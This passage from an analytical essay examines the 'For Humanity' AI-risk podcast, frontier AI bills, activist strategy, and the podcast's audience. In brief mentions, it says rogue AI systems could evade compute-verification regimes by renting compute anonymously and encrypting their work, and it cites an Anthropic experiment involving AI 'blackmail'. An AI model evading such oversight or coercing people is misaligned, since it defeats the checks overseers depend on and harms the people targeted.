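By mid-November 2026, New York had opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). According to StateScoop, the tougher bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would have state-licensed examiners check companies' safety practices. It would also let officials limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

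Bill Foster told Sherman in December 2025 how governments might enforce such a limit. According to The AI Risk Network's summary, verifying how computing power is used "could become humanity's safety net". Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, so inspectors who know where the chips are and how they are being used can tell whether a company or country is keeping to a limit. Both Aguirre's caps and a treaty with China would need this kind of verification.

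Foster also pointed out that rogue groups or rogue AI systems could get around it unnoticed if customers can rent computing power anonymously and encrypt their work. The remedy needs legislation, and he thinks Congress is structurally incapable of responding fast enough.

### Making unsafe AI bad for business

In January 2026 Peter Sparber, who had helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation, told Sherman that regulation almost always fails against powerful industries. He said AI companies were delaying rules, escaping enforcement and co-opting regulators as the tobacco industry had. The only strategy "with teeth", according to the notes, is to make unsafe AI bad for business. Sparber wanted campaigners to expose companies to liability, worry their investors and support local resistance to their projects. By March, when Sherman debated Max Winga in Brussels, he had adopted Sparber's goal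 as his own definition of winning.

The RAISE Act's history partly supports Sparber. The original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Caitlin Andrews reported that Hochul's final text reduced developers' duties further after pressure from the technology industry. Academic research also supports the comparison with tobacco. *'Big AI' is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms* (Robinson, 2026) describes a study by researchers at four universities, who found the AI industry copying techniques that tobacco, drug and oil companies have used to influence regulation.

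Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies are behaving radically differently from cigarette makers, who cast doubt on the evidence of harm and kept asking for more research. He says AI companies instead flood the debate with dangers that might arise in future. The tobacco comparison and Kayser-Bril's account could both be true, because a chief executive can warn of catastrophe in public while the company's lobbyists weaken a bill. Sherman and Daniel Roher complained of this in April 2026.

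Sparber's pessimism about law may also be out of date. Bradley Tusk, a political fixer who helped Uber win its fight to operate legally, says AI is too unpopular for his usual method of getting customers to pressure politicians. He thinks it quite possible that regulation will never again be as permissive as it is now, according to Semafor's *Silicon Valley’s go-to fixer on AI’s unfixable problem* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws. These laws mainly cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, but legislators can strengthen a weak law, and two in New York are now trying to do so.

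Sparber's alternative depends on the law too, because legislatures and courts decide when a victim can sue. If they don't allow a suit, a company has little to fear from liability. No one would be left to sue after extinction, so the threat of lawsuits would have to work by making companies careful about smaller disasters. Lawsuits and county hearings can slow American companies but would have little effect in China, so the objection to a one-sided pause applies to them just as much.

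Maxime Fournes, who appeared two weeks after Sparber, agreed that regulation alone would not be enough but drew a different conclusion. He wants a durable global movement, and told Sherman that even small protests matter. He saw data centers, job losses and harm to young people as sources of political leverage. In February Krueger argued similarly that AI is a crisis of governance and public awareness that research alone will not solve.

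These guests' positions are closer than an episode title like "Why Laws, Treaties, and Regulations Won't Save Us from AI" suggests. Sparber wants to frighten company boards, while Fournes and Krueger want to rouse the public, whose anger would also put pressure on those boards. But if the race argument is right, frightening one company at a time won't be enough, because its competitors will take its place. Only governments can make all the companies stop at once, which is the best reason to keep working on laws despite their poor record.

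### Who pays for the power?

Schlossberg's campaign is the podcast's most detailed example of local resistance. In 2014 Amazon's cloud computing business proposed a data center campus in Prince William County, Virginia, that required a new transmission line. She told Sherman that an electric utility can take private land for such a line and then charge the public for it, because the law treats the line as public infrastructure. She founded a coalition that fought Amazon and the utility, Dominion Energy, for four years. According to The AI Risk Network, the coalition proved that 97% of the line's power would serve Amazon and drafted a policy to make the company pay. The coalition lost the first round but eventually won.

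Her argument about AI follows from this. She says people with a blank check pick the Porsche, but choose more carefully when they spend their own money. She believes the data center industry already has far too much debt for its revenue, and that companies would have to pause if the public stopped subsidising its infrastructure.

Later events in her own county count against this. Prince William has roughly 130 active data centers and another 130 planned, according to the notes, so her victory over one line did not stop the building. Some companies now run gas turbines around the clock beside people's homes because the grid can't supply enough power. Schlossberg reasonably objects to the pollution, but companies that install their own generators are evidently willing to pay at least some of their own costs.

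Refusing a project outright is more powerful than a bill. Sherman told Ladish that when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops a project by one of the world's largest companies, it becomes harder to believe that the public is powerless. But the company can look for another town. Schlossberg's method is a good way to protect residents from paying for Amazon's power line, but it is a slow way to restrain AI and would have to work in a great many places at once.

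### What the companies and Congress have done

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

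The delay is some evidence against Russell's claim that chief executives cannot slow down alone, since Amodei did it without a deal with his rivals. But he chose a delay short enough to keep Anthropic in the race. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Other companies did not stop, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

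Amodei also wants legislation that would bind his competitors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors). OpenAI has been vaguer. It responded to the employees' letter by saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

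As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

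The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what Sherman's guests have asked for. It includes the liability that Aguirre and Sparber wanted, and its limits on growth could slow every American company at once, but it would not impose the pause that PauseAI demands. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the shortest timeline in Sherman's forecast had ended.

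## How does the show address people outside the field, and does it work?

When the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman in May 2025, he said publicly that stopping dangerous AI "starts with the general public understanding the dire moment we are in". That belief shapes how he speaks on *For Humanity*. He speaks to people who have never heard of alignment, and he wants them alarmed enough to act.

His language is blunt. In the same announcement, he described extinction as "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". He also swears, although in June 2025 he wrote in The AI Risk Network's notes that he was now bleeping curse words "for the algorithm". He often speaks as one parent to another. In January 2025 he interviewed Tara Steele, who runs an alliance for children's safety, about deepfakes as well as extinction. That November, he and the poker champion Liv Boeree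 discussed the role of "mama bear energy" in the movement.

The show description also promises listeners "heroes and villains". Sherman called the two sides of the Munk debate "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us". These labels make a technical argument easy to follow, but they are unfair to Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, who doubted that the danger was real. A listener who thinks of them as villains has less reason to find out why they doubted it.

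### Neither journalism nor opinion

In his standard text in 2024, Sherman wrote that the show only assembled known facts and drew attention to their "unthinkable probable outcome", meaning the death of everything living. Calling that outcome probable is an opinion, and a disputed one, since most published estimates are well below 50%. Public service announcements, by contrast, usually give advice that few experts would dispute, such as wearing a seat belt.

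Episode 63, from April 2025, is a harder test because it concerns a real death. Suchir Balaji, 26, had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI and left in August 2024. In October he publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law by training its models on other people's work. He died of a gunshot wound in his San Francisco apartment in November. The first autopsy concluded that he had killed himself, and recorded alcohol, amphetamines and the sedative GHB in his body.

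His parents, Poornima Rao and Balaji Ramamurthy, commissioned a second autopsy, which suggested that the first had missed another gunshot wound. They also pointed to other injuries, questioned the presence of GHB and suspected foul play. The authorities reaffirmed the finding of suicide.

The AI Risk Network includes all of this in its notes, so readers learn the official finding as well as the parents' doubts. But Sherman called the episode "Justice For Suchir", which implies that someone wronged Balaji, and the notes list no investigator or independent pathologist among the guests. It is reasonable to let grieving parents speak, but presenting their side under that title is advocacy. Balaji's public complaint was also about copyright, which has little to do with extinction.

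### A popular cause with few activists

In October 2024, Sherman and Holly Elmore discussed why the movement against superintelligence was so small when, according to the notes, polls showed that 60 to 80% of the public opposed building it. They said the movement's origins had limited it. By March 2026 the notes referred to "80% public support", and the April notes cited polls with roughly 80% agreement as evidence that most people already understand the risk.

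Opposing superintelligence, supporting a campaign and understanding a risk are different things, and the network doesn't name a poll for any of them. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an older poll in which 22% of people thought it moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. In a YouGov poll, 44% thought extinction from AI was at least somewhat likely, including 17% who thought it very likely. Yet 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI risks.

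More recent polls show that AI is unpopular. In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026), 46% of American voters viewed it negatively and 26% positively. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes that most Americans support government rules for AI. This finding comes closest to Sherman's figure, but someone can want rules for chatbots in schools without having a view on superintelligence.

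Sherman may therefore be right that a large majority would like AI restrained, but these polls don't show that four in five people understand or fear extinction. If most adults hardly worry about AI, one would expect the movement to be small.

### What should campaigners lead with?

Some of Sherman's guests think extinction is the wrong place to start. According to The AI Risk Network, the journalist Jacob Ward argued in December 2025 that focusing only on extinction alienates the public and weakens AI safety efforts. He would rather talk about the way convenient machines wear away people's ability to decide for themselves, and gave Google Maps as an early example. A month later, Maxime Fournes suggested that discussing present harms might be the best way to introduce newcomers to the larger danger.

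Philip Trippenbach spent a decade in journalism at the CBC and BBC and another in marketing, and now directs strategy at the Seismic Foundation, which runs campaigns to make the public care about AI risk. On the show in March 2026, he told Sherman that Google searches about AI and extinction had fallen behind searches about AI and jobs, children or suicide. He suggested that "This isn't fair" might be a stronger message than "we're all going to die".

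Search data is weak evidence for this, because a parent whose child is attached to a chatbot has an urgent reason to look for help, while someone who fears extinction may have nothing in particular to look up. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested the messages directly on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper proposes three reasons for this last result: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

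Trippenbach's employer has an interest in this result, but a separate study of more than 10,000 people had a similar one. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that participants who read different accounts of AI were more concerned about bias, disinformation and lost jobs than about future threats to humanity. The study is also somewhat encouraging for Sherman, because reading about catastrophe did raise people's concern about it, and the findings count against the common complaint that talk of doom distracts from present harms.

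*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares what it calls the world's largest AI safety protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is uneven because signing takes less effort than marching and a town can see exactly what it will win. It still suggests that people act more readily on a visible, local threat. The essay also reports a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

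Some evidence points the other way, though it is mostly about attention. Jeffrey Ladish told an audience of video creators in Berkeley that when he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", they ask to hear more. At the same event, Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, said a video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Frightening words clearly attract viewers, but view counts don't show whether those viewers then write to a legislator or join a group.

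At the PauseAI gathering in Brussels in March 2026, Sherman and Max Winga debated what the AI Risk Network describes as a choice between talking about extinction directly and "meet[ing] people where they are" with harms happening now. The notes don't record who won or which side each man took, but they convey Sherman's mood: "Nothing is working. Not fast enough. Not at the scale we need."

Sherman has moved towards present harms, so the podcast's description of itself as solely about extinction is out of date. By mid-2026 he had covered manipulative chatbot design, young people's job prospects, Dorothy Bartomeo's AI husband and the data center next to Holly Ridge. The broader show probably has a better chance of reaching people, but someone who joins over an electricity bill may leave once the company agrees to pay it, and Sherman needs that person to stay until AI is safe.

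### Schlossberg hears the case

Sherman tried to persuade a campaigner of this kind, Elena Schlossberg, in a May 2026 interview. According to The AI Risk Network, he began by appealing to authority. He told her that the companies building AI say it could cause human extinction, that leading scientists agree, and that the developers admit they don't fully understand or control their systems. He then gave his argument from curiosity.

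Schlossberg rejected the idea of a machine with a mind of its own. As a former school counselor, she counted self-awareness as part of intelligence, and she didn't think current models had it. But she accepted that AI could destroy humanity by accident. She said a system that makes mistakes quickly and on a large scale might "trigger something that ends up being the end of mankind", especially if governments let AI control nuclear weapons. She compared this risk to *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than to *Terminator*.

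Sherman didn't need to win the argument about self-awareness, since a system can pursue a goal without being self-aware. But he also didn't persuade her of his main claim, that a superintelligent system would escape control. She agreed with him about slowing down, but she had wanted that before he began. Her method was still to cut off the industry's cheap power, as it had been for twelve years.

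Sherman asked Schlossberg how her supporters would react if he spoke about extinction for ten minutes at one of their meetings. She was encouraging, and described people who supply the data center industry realising, once they understood the whole situation, that they might lose from it too. Her coalition already includes Democrats and Republicans who agree on little besides clean water and affordable electricity. Her response is promising for Sherman, but she was about as receptive a stranger as he could have found, and a data center electrician in the same county would be a better test.

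### Hired and dismissed by CAIS

The Center for AI Safety wanted Sherman to address people outside the field on a much larger scale. It made him its director of public engagement and national spokesperson, with plans for new podcasts, emotional video advertisements and partnerships with influencers.

Sherman's job at CAIS lasted only weeks. A compilation of clips from the podcast circulated online, including remarks about what the public would do to AI labs, and CAIS dismissed him. The remarks are known only from paraphrases, which differ. In one, Sherman said that people would try to destroy the labs if they understood how great the danger was. In a harsher one, from someone who thought the remarks dangerous, he said that people should burn the labs down. The first is a prediction, which he could have made without wanting it to come true, but the second would be a call for arson. CAIS's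 statement about the dismissal is also known only from other people's descriptions.

Critics of the decision, several of them in the effective altruism movement, thought CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign. They argued that Sherman talks for hours, and that speculating about how an endangered public might react is reasonable if the danger is as great as he believes. Others defended CAIS, arguing that an organisation that lobbies legislators needs allies, and that a public speaker has to consider the most unstable listener as well as the average one.

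CAIS had good reason not to want a national spokesperson whom opponents could quote on burning down labs. It had less excuse for being surprised, because Sherman had published more than 60 episodes and CAIS had printed his line about slaughtered families in its own announcement. In June 2026, CAIS gave the work to Rochelle Nadhiri, a communications strategist and former executive at Robinhood and Meta (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

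Near the end of an episode on 5 June 2025, Sherman made a statement on non-violence, which the notes summarise as "Violence is never OK. Full stop." In the same episode he announced the new nonprofit that became GuardRailNow.

He had to make the point again that November, about a former guest. In October 2024 he had interviewed Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, a group that blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and described itself as nonviolent. The podcast promoted the episode with Kirchner's words "I'm willing to DIE for this" (Weiss-Blatt, 2025, *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*). A year later Stop AI expelled Kirchner, saying he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. He then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

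Sherman publicly begged Kirchner not to do anything violent. He also deleted the interview and *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a documentary he had made with Stop AI, which by then had 60,000 views. The podcast's feed now has no episode 49 or 55. Sherman may not have wanted to give Kirchner a platform, but the deletions make it harder to check what the two men said.

### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

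On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. He had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction, Nolan reported. None of the accounts discussed here connects him to *For Humanity*.

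OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and Altman called on people to de-escalate. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that Altman had used similar language himself. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes a more careful version of Lehane's argument in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. She argues that people who think the world is about to end will tolerate more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She cites the Unabomber, Islamic State and white supremacists as precedents. These cases show that apocalyptic beliefs can accompany violence, but not how often such beliefs cause it, and most people who expect the end times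 never hurt anyone.

*You can't trust violence* calls it a double standard to blame people who warn about AI for what others do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, thinks the wider rise in political violence needs an explanation that has nothing to do with AI. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he wrote that the reaction that alarmed him most came from members of the public, who cheered on Instagram for reasons unrelated to extinction. An earlier shooting supports his view. Fortune (2026) reported that someone fired at the home of an Indiana city councilman after he backed a data center.

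The podcast came up in this argument only through its deleted documentary. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, cited Holly Elmore's interview with Sherman in the film as an example of "raising the stakes about doom", but added that Elmore was "never advocating violence" (Fortune (2026)).

If Sherman is right about the danger, he can't be expected to keep quiet because a stranger might react violently. But he could make the same case without making anyone a villain. Calling the head of a company a killer adds nothing to the evidence that AI is dangerous, and it gives an unstable listener someone to blame.

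### How many people does it reach?

The figures for the podcast's audience are hard to reconcile. The Center for AI Safety said it had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in May 2025. Connor Leahy's interview had 3,893 views, according to its notes, and The AI Risk Network's Apple page showed nine ratings in June 2026, averaging 4.4 out of 5.

Each number measures something different. People who subscribe may never watch again. The Leahy figure is an early count, because the notes reached the podcast feed only six days after the interview went up on YouTube on 19 November 2024. It also predates much of the reported growth. Apple ratings come only from people who use Apple's app and choose to rate a show, so nine ratings could easily mean hundreds or thousands of listeners, though they do suggest that few people follow the podcast closely in that app.

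Advertising may explain part of the gap. On The AI Risk Network's funding page, a commenter observed that its videos had many views but very few likes, and asked whether it had bought the views. Lindsay Langenhoven, who works for the network, replied that engagement varies and that the team had "recently prioritized reach". She did not say whether it had bought views, but she had told another commenter that donations would help pay for salaries and advertising. Paying to promote a video is legitimate and common, but views gained through advertising are weaker evidence that people wanted to watch.

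*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compares channels by how much they achieve per dollar. It multiplies a video's views by its length and the share that people watch, then adjusts for the quality of the audience, how well the message comes across and how much the funder agrees with it. Good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar, against roughly 8 unadjusted minutes for paid promotion on YouTube. The best results came from creators who earn money from their work and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts did worse, which counts against For Humanity, whose episodes often last more than an hour.

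The network costs about $50,000 a month, so to compete at 150 adjusted minutes per dollar, it would need roughly 7.5 million adjusted minutes a month. If every quality factor is 1 and people watch a third of a 90-minute episode, each view yields 30 minutes, and the network would need 250,000 views a month. A creator who commented on the ranking thought a third was too optimistic, because viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched only 12%. At that rate, the network would need nearly 700,000 views a month. Counting its shorter videos would change these estimates, and so would different quality ratings, which are the most subjective part of the method.

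Other groups have found it easier to reach people through established creators than through their own channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Control AI's own YouTube videos received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator brought 1.6 million.

In March 2025 Sherman asked Anthony Aguirre for $10 million to fund a more ambitious plan. He was convinced that within six months he could make extinction risk "dinner table conversation on every street in America", according to The AI Risk Network. The plan was detailed, and he was ready to launch it within 24 hours of receiving the money.

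If Sherman spent all $10 million on YouTube promotion at 8 minutes per dollar, he would get 80 million minutes of viewing, or about 37 seconds for each of America's roughly 130 million households. If he matched the best channels, he would get 1.5 to 3 billion adjusted minutes, or very roughly 10 to 25 minutes per household. That might start some conversations at dinner, but he would have to be as efficient as the best creators while spending far more than most of them ever have. The network's recorded funding is about $199,000, or 2% of what he asked for, so nobody has tested the promise.
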